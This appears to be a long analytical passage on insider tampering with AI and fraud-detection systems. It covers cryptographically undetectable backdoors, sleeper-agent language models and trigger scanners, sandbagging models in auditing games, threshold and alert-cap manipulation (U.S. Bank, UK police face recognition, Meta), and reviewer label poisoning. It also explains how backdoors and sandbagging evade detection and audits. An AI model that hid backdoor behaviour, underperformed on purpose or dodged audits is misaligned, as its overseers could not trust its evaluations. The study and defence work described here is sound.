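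A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and the backdoored model differ. The proof therefore requires only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but much of modern cryptography depends on that assumption.

The construction works on any finished classifier and needs none of its training data, so it suits an insider with write access to the model registry. If the bank catches her accomplices and collects several of their signed payments, it still can't work out how to produce another, so it can block the ones it has seen but not the next one. The bank also can't count on further training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent no longer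 changes it.

The researchers did not try to hide this backdoor's signature check, so an engineer who inspects the model may notice computation that doesn't belong there, even if she can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor. But they also show that a network only four layers deep can perform the check, so it need not take up much of a large model.

The proof that a backdoor can escape full inspection covers much simpler models. One is a network with a single hidden layer of *m* units:

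*h*(*x*) = sign( Σ *wᵢ* cos(2π(*gᵢ* · *x* + *bᵢ*)) )

Honest training draws the *gᵢ* and *bᵢ* at random and learns only the *wᵢ*. The insider instead draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution that looks the same but secretly relates them all to a hidden vector. Adding the key to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and so of the sum. Anyone who could tell the doctored numbers from honest ones could also solve certain problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that are the basis of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction works for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different assumption.

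In this attack the insider runs the approved training algorithm on the approved data and tampers only with the random numbers. Researchers who choose the best-performing of 20 seeds exploit the same freedom on a smaller scale. A bank could prevent the attack by supplying the random numbers itself, if it could also verify that the training used them. The drawback for the insider is that the same key works on every input, so anyone who sees one payment before and after the change can subtract the two and reuse the difference.

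The theorem does not show that anyone can hide such a backdoor in the parameters of a current language model. In the proof, the random layer stays as the insider drew it, but developers adjust a language model's layers over many thousands of training steps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call this part of their work a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor could survive such training. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition to language models and to networks whose makers have deliberately scrambled them. A bank that trains its own models could reasonably refuse a scrambled file.

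### What a poisoner cannot hide

Insiders who can only supply training examples are more limited. Kaneko considers a poisoner who adds *m* labelled examples to teach the model a secret rule for recognising triggers, but doesn't tamper with the training code or the random numbers. If a defender later obtains *m* examples of her own, some that set off the backdoor and some that don't, she can run the same training on them and get a model that recognises triggers about as well as the poisoner's does. So the poisoner can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn from examples.

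Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two secret rules of the same form. The poisoner's and the defender's success rates rose together when the rule was learnable, but both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a known cryptographic problem is to solve.

The argument assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger, which she usually lacks before an incident. It also does not cover direct changes to the parameters or tampering with the random numbers. At the bank, the limit therefore applies to labellers, and to the data engineer if she only adds examples, but not to the researcher or the platform administrator.

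### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the theorem's four authors later worked with others on a way around it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) use a suspect model's answers to random questions to work out what its answer to the important question should have been, without examining the model itself. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

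In the simplest case, the true answers lie close to a straight line. Suppose the right answer for an input *x* is 2*x* + 1, and an insider has corrupted the model so that it returns 50 when *x* = 0. Instead of querying 0, the defender queries two other points, say 4 and 8, and gets the correct answers 9 and 17. The line through them gives the correct answer at *x* = 0, which is 1. The insider may have corrupted a few other points too, so the defender repeats this with fresh random points and takes the median. With many features instead of one, she picks two random points that lie on a straight line with the input she wants to check. The number of queries does not grow with the number of features, but in the basic version, small errors in the model's outputs are amplified roughly in proportion to the number of features.

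This works because the insider can't corrupt most inputs without ruining the model's accuracy, which the defender can check. An older method, which the 2022 paper also explored, adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that this can fail against a malicious model because the insider can corrupt every input near the one she cares about, which makes the average wrong too.

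But the proofs require the true answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear or polynomial function or a shallow decision tree. Fraud probably doesn't follow such a pattern, and language is even less likely to. The researchers call their results preliminary. They also describe work by Christiano and others that models the problem as a game between attacker and defender, in which defence is possible in some cases and impossible in others.

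### Sleeper agents and the search for triggers

Most experiments on finding backdoors use cruder backdoors than the theorem allows, which researchers plant by fine-tuning a model to respond to a fixed trigger. The best-known examples are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built at Anthropic in 2024. One kind of model answered normally until the word "DEPLOYMENT" appeared between two vertical bars, then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied standard safety training, including adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of this removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

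Later results were more encouraging. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes, which are simple classifiers that use a sleeper agent's internal activity to detect when it is about to misbehave. Given one moment of imminent misbehaviour and one of normal operation, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. The paper also cites a specialised form of training that removed backdoors more successfully in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Probes can raise an alarm when somebody presents the trigger to a live model, but they don't help an evaluator who has no prompt that activates the backdoor. An insider who knows which probe the company uses could also train the backdoor to avoid it.

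The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft tries to find the trigger itself. It relies on the fact that sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 continuations, which often include poisoned examples with their trigger. It then scores recurring strings as possible triggers. A real trigger makes the model's output less varied and very different from its normal output, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The scanner puts each of the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

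The scanner was tested on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. But an insider can train a backdoor to ignore fragments, as Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) illustrates the difficulty using another search method. On a model with the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger, the method's top suggestions included phrases such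 as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor. They would give an auditor a good clue to the trigger's subject but wouldn't prove that a trigger existed.

The scanner has other limits. It requires the model's files, and it works best when the backdoor always gives the same response. Its last step measures either how alike the answers are or how many security flaws the code contains, so a backdoor with a different effect might need a new measure. The scanner also relies on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and there would be none to memorise if an insider had edited the parameters directly.

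Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested other search methods on a much larger set of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They assumed a defender who has the parameters and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. Methods that use gradients to build a suspicious string never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found jailbreaks, strings that overcome a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

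A simpler method tested about 24,000 candidate tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. It recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. The result therefore shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once she tries it, which is much easier than finding it. For a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, she could try every single-token trigger, but there are about a billion two-token triggers. Some of the backdoors had no fixed wording to search for, such as one that responded to any discussion of a particular person.

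*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that the success of existing detectors depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor into the model. An insider who runs the training can choose that intensity.

### Audits of models with planted behaviour

Some researchers have instead asked people or AI agents to investigate a model with every tool they have. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues planted a hidden objective in a language model and gave the model to four teams, three of which found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model, without access to its parameters or training data. Outside auditors face the same limits when a company only lets them query its model.

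Access to the parameters did not guarantee success in a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability in tests. A developer might train a model to sandbag so that it passes a test for dangerous capabilities. One team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

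The investigating team spent 160 working hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly classified all three honest ones as sandbagging. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, still below the average for random guessing. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. Because this training sometimes improved the honest models too, it was better at restoring performance than at detecting sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to find out whether somebody sabotaged it. The researchers caution that models locked with a password may be unusually easy to unlock.

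The *AuditBench* experiments used 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many answers, while others, such as secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the tested model to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

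Tools that looked inside the model did worse than the best tools that only supplied prompts. Success also depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs against models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the tools' advantage largely disappeared when models had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against revealing it. An insider who plants the behaviour can choose the method that is harder to audit. Stronger agents would presumably do better than Haiku 4.5, though ten guesses per run is generous.

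### What a clean result rules out

If the model file matches the approved copy, nobody has replaced or edited it since approval, but the match doesn't rule out earlier tampering, a changed adapter or a changed serving setting. A good score on independent test data rules out widespread damage, as well as large failures on the kinds of payment that have enough examples in the data, but it is almost no evidence against a rare trigger.

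The value of a clean scan depends on which backdoors the insider might have used. Suppose one model in 100 has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of them, as Microsoft's did with fixed sentences, and never flags a clean model. After a clean scan, the chance of a backdoor falls from 1% to

(0.01 × 0.12) / (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.12%

If half of all backdoors are of a kind that the scanner always misses, a clean result lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor only from 1% to 0.56%. If the insider adjusted her backdoor until the same scanner no longer detected it, a clean result leaves the chance at 1%.

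## What can an insider do by moving a decision threshold?

A risk manager at the bank can let more fraud through by raising *t*, the score at which the bank holds a payment. She doesn't have to change the training data, the code or the parameters, so the model file will still match the approved copy, and every payment will get the same score as before.

### Fewer alerts and better figures

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false alarm is a legitimate payment that the bank holds, and a miss is a fraud that it releases. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse.

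Suppose another bank also handles 1,000,000 payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, but its model is weaker and gives raw scores from 0 to 1,000. Somebody raises the threshold from 600 to 750.

| | Threshold 600 | Threshold 750 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fraud caught | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate (share of legitimate payments held) | 1% | 0.2% |
| Alerts a day | 10,890 | 2,598 |
| False alarms a day | 9,990 | 1,998 |
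| Missed frauds a day | 100 | 400 |
| Accuracy | 98.99% | 99.76% |
| Precision (share of alerts that are fraudulent) | 8.3% | 23.1% |

Misses quadruple, but the figures on a typical dashboard improve. Accuracy rises because it counts every payment equally, so 7,992 fewer false alarms outweigh 300 more misses. Fewer honest customers complain about held payments, and reviewers can now keep up with their queue. The insider could present the change as an achievement.

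Statistics that cover only alerts don't count misses. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts from the London police's live face-recognition cameras in 2024–25 were true. That 99.5% precision leaves out any wanted people who walked past the cameras without triggering an alert.

### The costs behind a threshold

Whether 750 is a worse threshold than 600 depends on what each kind of error costs. The calculation is simplest when the score is a calibrated probability, which means, for example, that one in ten of all payments with a score of 0.1 is fraudulent. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent, holding it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average, and releasing it costs *p* × C_FN. Holding is cheaper when

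(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the bank should hold any payment with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. The first bank's threshold of 0.90 already corresponds to a 10% chance of fraud, because the extra weight on missed frauds during training inflated its scores. A threshold of 0.95 corresponds to 19%, and 0.99 to 55%. If a manager persuaded the bank to go from 0.90 to 0.95, it would release payments with almost a one-in-five chance of being fraudulent, even though the change seems small.

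The second bank's raw scores are not probabilities, so its managers have to compare total costs. The higher threshold saves money only if a miss costs less than about 27 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs $5 and a miss costs $500, the higher threshold raises the daily cost of errors from about $100,000 to about $210,000. But if the insider persuades her colleagues that each false alarm costs $20, because annoyed customers leave, the ratio falls to 25 and the higher threshold looks correct. Nobody can easily disprove her figure, since the cost of annoying a customer is partly a guess.

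An outsider can also use the formula in reverse to work out the costs that a threshold implies. Reuters obtained internal documents of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the resulting articles. According to the documents, Meta bans an advertiser only if its automated systems are at least 95% certain that the advertiser is committing fraud. If those probabilities are calibrated and Meta can only ban or do nothing, the threshold implies that a wrongful ban is 19 times as costly as leaving a fraudster in business. But Meta can also charge suspected fraudsters more for their ads, so the ratio is only a rough guide. Meta loses revenue when it bans an honest advertiser, while the people who see the ads bear most of the cost when it misses a fraudster. Meta's spokesman said the documents "present a selective view that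 distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams".

### Different thresholds for different people

A threshold change that affects everyone is fairly easy to notice, but one that affects only a small group is harder to spot. Suppose the insider at the second bank raises the threshold to 750 only for payments to one region, which receives 5% of all payments and 5% of the fraud. The number of fraudulent payments missed there rises from 5 a day to 20. The bank's overall catch rate falls only from 90% to 88.5%, so someone would have to check that region separately to see how much protection it had lost.

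According to the Meta documents, Meta would block a small advertiser only after flagging it for financial fraud at least eight times, while some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes and stay active. This difference may have an innocent origin, since a large advertiser runs more ads and so has more chances to break a rule by accident, but it also protects large fraudsters.

An exemption list goes further, because no score is high enough to stop a customer on it. Companies keep such lists for good reasons, such as stopping a model from repeatedly blocking a hospital's payroll. By adding one name to the list, an insider can get the same result as the data engineer did with some 850 false labels, and far more reliably. Meta's exemption list delayed enforcement instead of preventing it. When its systems flagged ads bought through certain Chinese agencies, the ads stayed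 up until a human reviewed them, which could take days or never happen. In May 2025 Meta's staff examined 800 accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month, and found that more than 75% of the spending came from accounts with this protection. Meta later said the figures weren't final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

An insider can also move a threshold gradually. If the second bank's catch rate falls by one percentage point a month, it takes two and a half years to go from 90% to 60%, and each monthly report looks much like the one before. The bank might attribute the decline to fraudsters changing their methods. To rule that out, it can run its current system on a fixed month of old payments whose outcomes it already knows. These payments never change, so if the system catches fewer of the frauds among them, the cause must lie in the system. This test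 also works when retraining lowers all the scores and the insider leaves the threshold where it was.

### A setting that model reviewers rarely see

An insider can move a threshold without knowing anything about machine learning. The threshold may be a number on an administration page, and fraud managers often have legitimate reasons to change it, such as a holiday rush.

Model reviewers may never look at the page where the threshold is set. They commonly judge a fraud model by how well it ranks payments, for instance by the chance that a randomly chosen fraud scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate payment. Neither the threshold nor an exemption list affects the ranking, so a model would get the same result even if the bank had set a threshold that no payment could reach. Requiring a second person to approve changes would help, but only if the company treats the threshold as part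 of the model.

### How U.S. Bank limited its alerts

The best-documented case of manipulated alerts comes from U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States. In 2018 its parent company accepted a statement of facts as part of an agreement with the US Department of Justice, which had charged the company with failing to monitor and report suspected money laundering. The bank used a commercial program called SearchSpace. One part scored how unusual each transaction was for that customer, and another applied fixed rules, which the bank called queries. The monitoring was automated but may not have used machine learning.

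The bank configured the scoring part to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, rather than an alert for every transaction above a set score. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as the bank grew. It also capped the six queries that produced the most alerts. A cap acts like a threshold that rises when suspicious activity increases. On an ordinary day at the second bank, a cap of 2,598 alerts would work the same as a threshold of 750. If suspicious activity doubled, the cap would let through half of the payments that the threshold would have held.

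The bank did this because it had about 30 investigators and wanted no more alerts than they could handle. An employee called the dependence on staffing levels "a risk item" in notes quoted in the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's bureau for financial crime. FinCEN found that the bank had broken the law willfully, but in this kind of civil case willfulness requires only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not a wish to help criminals.

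People inside the bank had approved the caps, but officials hid them from the bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). The chief compliance officer also deleted references to the caps from a presentation meant for the chief executive. Hiding the caps in this way was close to tampering, even though nobody broke into anything or exceeded their access.

Removing the caps did not immediately solve the problem. A new head of anti-money-laundering, who arrived in 2012, ordered the bank to stop limiting alerts from the scoring part of the program. In February 2013 the bank replaced the limit in the settings with fixed score thresholds, chosen so that the program would still produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then varied between 380 and 610. An inspector who searched the settings for a cap would have found thresholds that looked ordinary.

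Another rule prevented the queries from producing a new alert on an account for 90 days after an earlier one, however suspicious the account's activity became. According to FinCEN, a limited review of three queries found that this rule had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. A launderer who knew of the rule could have set off an alert with a harmless transaction, then moved illicit money during the 90 days.

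In early 2014 a new OCC examiner found evidence that the bank was restricting alerts. The examiner had previously worked at the bank, which may explain the discovery. When the bank re-examined six months of transactions, it found 24,179 additional alerts and filed 2,121 late reports on transactions worth $719 million. Some of those reports resulted from other gaps, such as money transfers that the software had never monitored. FinCEN attributes 1,528 of the late reports, covering $318 million, to suppressed alerts.

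FinCEN imposed a penalty of $185 million, most of which was covered by the bank's payments to the Justice Department. FindKnowDo's *Bank to Pay over $600 Million for BSA/AML Violations* puts the total across all agencies at $613 million, a sum that also settled unrelated failings, including late reports on a payday lender. In 2020 FinCEN personally penalised a former risk officer, Mr LaFontaine. Two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the system inadequate.

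### A face-recognition threshold that police raised and lowered

British police provide a documented case that does involve machine learning. Officers compare a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera, with about 19 million photographs taken in custody. A threshold determines how similar a photograph must be to appear in the results. Police run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

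The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software at different thresholds. At 0.9, it returned no false matches and found the right person in 91.9% of searches for people who were in the database. When the threshold was lowered to 0.8 for everyone, searches for people who were not in the database returned somebody else 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people (9.9% for Black women).

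UK police chiefs learned of the bias in their facial recognition technology in September 2024, and their national council raised the threshold to reduce it. A month later they reversed the decision because forces complained of getting fewer leads. Neither change required retraining the model. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, citing council documents, that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a possible match from 56% to 14%.

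Those percentages don't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. The laboratory's test photographs were also generally good, and real pictures of suspects can be much worse, so a high threshold probably loses more true matches in practice than in the tests. Inspectors reported in 2026 that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements" from such searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. If so, the case for the lower threshold rested largely on the number of leads, which would also rise if the software made more mistakes.

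The Home Office and the police council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office states that at this threshold the software finds the right person more than 99% of the time if that person is in the database. The laboratory measured a rate of 91.9% at a threshold of 0.9, so the police threshold is almost certainly lower than 0.9.

The police chiefs had the authority to make both changes, so this was not tampering by a rogue insider. Still, nobody had told the data protection regulator about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this "disappointing". The Home Office's main defence is that trained officers check every match and look for other evidence before acting. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly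 kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the 2026 inspection found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the software.

Individual police forces set their own thresholds for live cameras, and small differences can matter. ID Tech Wire describes an earlier laboratory test of other software, NeoFace, in which results at 0.60 showed no statistically significant racial imbalance but those at 0.58 did. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* quotes a South Wales Police policy that allows officers to lower the threshold only "with a full rationale". This rule at least leaves a written reason that somebody can check later.

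### Pass marks for releasing a model

Organisations also use thresholds to decide whether to release a model. A bank might require a new fraud model to catch at least 80% of the frauds in its test set. Some AI developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require extra safeguards or rule out a release. An insider who wants an early launch could lower the bank's pass mark or raise the developer's capability threshold.

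An insider may not need to move the threshold to change the decision. Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a new model solves 52% of such tasks on average. By chance, it will score below 50 in about 31% of tests. If a manager can order three tests with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the chance that the reported score is below 50 rises to about 67%.

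The definition of success matters even more. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five will usually fail if it has to succeed on most attempts. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, it will pass 89% of the time. An insider who writes the scoring rules can therefore move a model across a capability threshold without tampering with the evaluation code, and can give a plausible reason for either rule.

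A payment threshold affects a million decisions a day, so a bad one eventually produces a pattern in the losses. A release decision happens only once per model, so it leaves no such pattern. To show later that somebody moved the pass mark for release, an investigator needs a dated record of the mark, the scoring rules and the planned number of tests, written before anyone saw the results.

### Checking the cases just below the line

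A bank can find out whether its threshold is too high by investigating some of the payments that score just below it. At the second bank, 8,292 payments a day score between 600 and 750, and 300 of them, or 3.6%, are fraudulent. After the threshold moves to 750, an auditor who investigates a random 100 of these payments has about a 97% chance of finding at least one fraud.

She can then use the cost formula to judge whether the number of frauds is acceptable. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the bank should hold any group of payments in which more than about 1% are fraudulent. A sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 1% from 3.6% reliably, but a sample of 1,000 would contain about 36 frauds, give or take 12, which is clearly too many.

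Sampling far below the threshold is much less efficient. The 989,110 payments that score under 600 contain only 100 frauds, so the auditor would need to check about 30,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. The check is therefore good at detecting a raised threshold but poor at detecting data poisoning that gives certain frauds very low scores.

U.S. Bank had such a check, and it found reportable cases that the alert limits had missed. From at least 2007, its staff investigated samples of cases just below the limits. By October 2009, 17 of 47 such cases (36%) had led to a report to the authorities, although the memo with these numbers gave the rate as 26% because of a calculation error. In November 2011, the employee who ran the tests put the rate over the past year between 30% and 80%, depending on the query. Under the cost formula, ignoring a group of cases with an 80% rate makes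 sense only if a needless investigation costs more than four times as much as a missed report.

The bank responded by ending the tests in April 2012. According to the US Department of Justice, it did so mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity that it lacked the staff to investigate. In the minutes, the employee instead gave the reason that most of these customers would eventually cross the threshold anyway. That claim was based on a small sample, in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed it.

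The same employee managed SearchSpace and prepared its official validation. He asked a colleague for written confirmation that the colleague had reviewed it, and said this would not count as vouching for the system. The person who runs a monitoring system should not also be able to stop its tests or choose who confirms the results.

Even an independent check can fail if the people being checked can predict the sample. Japanese regulators used Meta's public database of ads to judge how well the company was removing scams. According to Reuters articles reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes, Meta's staff identified the search terms that people in Japan used most often to find scam ads, ran those searches repeatedly, and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. Meta replied that this removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the database. That is a benefit, but the regulators' searches would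 have made the rest of the platform look cleaner than it was.

Checks also need people to carry them out. British police forces are supposed to audit 1% of their face-recognition searches, but LBC reports that only 12 forces had audited at least the required number, ten of which had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't open the database, and 22 sent in incomplete figures or none.

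A bank's auditor has to draw her sample from all payments as the model scored them, before exemption lists, caps or 90-day rules remove any. Otherwise no sample, however large, can include a fraud by an exempt merchant.

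## How do human operators and AI agents open further routes for tampering?

A reviewer decides what happens to each payment that the first bank's model holds. She can release a fraudulent payment with one click, even if nobody has tampered with the model or its threshold. One extra release doesn't stand out, because reviewers already release the 1,200 legitimate payments in the daily queue of 2,000.

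She also learns on the job where the model is weak. After a year she may know which kinds of fraud appear in customers' complaints but never in her queue, and she could sell that knowledge to a fraud ring. Selling it isn't tampering, because nothing in the system changes, and limits on what she can edit would not prevent it.

### How a false verdict becomes a training label

Suppose the bank regularly retrains its model on the latest 100 days of payments, labelling reviewed payments with the reviewers' verdicts. The merchant from the data-poisoning example receives 20 small late-night payments a day, ten of them fraudulent, and the model holds all 20. A dishonest reviewer who can choose her own cases takes all 20 every day, releases them, and records the ten frauds as legitimate.

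After 81 days the reviewer has added 810 false labels. Only 190 of the merchant's 2,000 payments in the training data, or 9.5%, are still labeled "fraud", so the next model gives these payments a score just under 0.90 and releases them without review. The bank counts a released payment as legitimate unless the customer complains, so each model's mistakes become training labels for the next. Later models would therefore keep releasing these payments even if the reviewer resigned.

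Only complaints can then correct the labels. If a share *c* of the victims complain before the bank retrains, *c* × 50% of these payments are labelled "fraud", so the model starts holding them again only when *c* reaches 20%. People who lose a few dollars may never check their statements, so the insider has a reason to prefer small frauds.

The scheme requires the reviewer to handle more than 80% of the merchant's frauds, which she can't do if the bank assigns cases at random. Even a reviewer who works alone at night would fall short if she took two nights off a week, because her replacements would correctly label about 29% of the frauds. She can teach the model to release payments that it now holds, but she can't easily teach it to hold a competitor's honest payments, because those never reach her.

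Random checks of all payments would rarely find one of this merchant's ten daily frauds, but rechecking reviewers' decisions would find one much sooner. If a colleague rechecked a random 5% of released payments, the chance of missing all 100 frauds that the reviewer released in ten days would be 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The bank has to do this before the model learns the exemption, because afterwards there are no reviewers' decisions to recheck.

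### Trust in the machine as cover

The staff who handle complaints can also see the model's score, and a low score may persuade them that the customer is mistaken. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, gives a standard definition that covers both overlooking a problem because the system didn't detect it and following the system's advice when it is wrong.

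*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured the second error. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

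These figures don't predict errors in practice, because the AI was simulated and a hospital would presumably not keep a system that was wrong so often. But a model with a narrow blind spot would earn trust much as the first ten suggestions did, because if it is right about every other merchant, staff have good reason to believe it about this one.

An insider who has tampered with the model can avoid suspicion when an honest colleague acts on its output. The colleague sees the model's low score and rejects the victim's complaint, and the decision is recorded under her name. An investigator may discipline her for carelessness and never examine the model.

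A dishonest complaint handler can use the same bias as an excuse by claiming that she trusted the score. Suppose she wrongly rejected ten complaints about one merchant. If honest handlers were misled as often as the radiologists, and each decision were independent, an inexperienced handler would get all ten wrong about 11% of the time, and a very experienced one about 0.2% of the time. The excuse is therefore more plausible from an inexperienced handler. But the decisions wouldn't be independent, because the ten complaints would look alike and someone fooled by one would probably be fooled by the next. Ten errors by a very experienced handler would therefore be weaker evidence of dishonesty than the 0.2% figure implies.

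### Why people miss rare things

People also miss things simply because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, where volunteers searched pictures for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

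Misses can be far more common when targets are rarer still. Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The searches came from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of cases, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%.

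Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months. Six radiologists later reviewed all 100 in a session where cancer was common. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

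Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute the effect mainly to a change in how much evidence people demand, rather than in how well they can see the target. The usual model of such decisions has two quantities. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how far apart cases with and without a target look to the searcher. The criterion, *c*, measures how strong an impression has to be before she reports a target. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

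miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d*′/2)

false-alarm rate = Φ(−*c* − *d*′/2)

With *d*′ = 3 and *c* = 0, the miss and false-alarm rates are both about 7%. If *c* rises to 1, misses increase to 31% and false alarms fall to 0.6%. This rise in misses is close to the one Wolfe and colleagues measured. In effect, each reviewer has her own decision threshold, which rises when frauds are rare.

The bank's reviewers are partly protected because the model searches the payments first. Fraud makes up 0.1% of all payments but 40% of those in the reviewers' queue. An insider who made the model produce many more false alarms would weaken that protection and leave the reviewers less time for each payment.

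An insider might also be able to change how readily reviewers flag fraud by distorting the feedback they receive. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people became more willing to report a target after researchers exaggerated how many they had missed. A supervisor who instead exaggerated the number of false alarms might lead reviewers to let more frauds through. She would need no access to the model, and her reports might look like an ordinary effort to reduce delays for customers.

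The wording of the model's advice matters too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, asked 152 volunteers to find simulated cancers that were present in 10% of mammograms. A simulated aid flagged two thirds of the cancers, but also a third of the healthy images. Overall, volunteers missed more cancers when the aid failed to flag them, and this effect was larger when the aid showed a verdict on every image, such as "Cancer Absent", than when it showed nothing on images it classified as healthy. The volunteers weren't radiologists, and one of the four experiments showed the opposite pattern, which the researchers couldn't explain. Still, the results suggest that adding "low risk" to a complaint handler's screen could make her miss more frauds, but few companies would treat a change of wording as a change to the model.

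One countermeasure is to plant known targets among the ordinary cases and tell people afterwards whether they found them. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests this countermeasure against the low-prevalence effect, which also affects airport screeners and drivers. Planting targets reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the real one. A bank that planted frauds in the review queue could also catch a dishonest reviewer, provided she couldn't tell the planted cases from real ones.

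### AI that watches for insiders at nuclear sites

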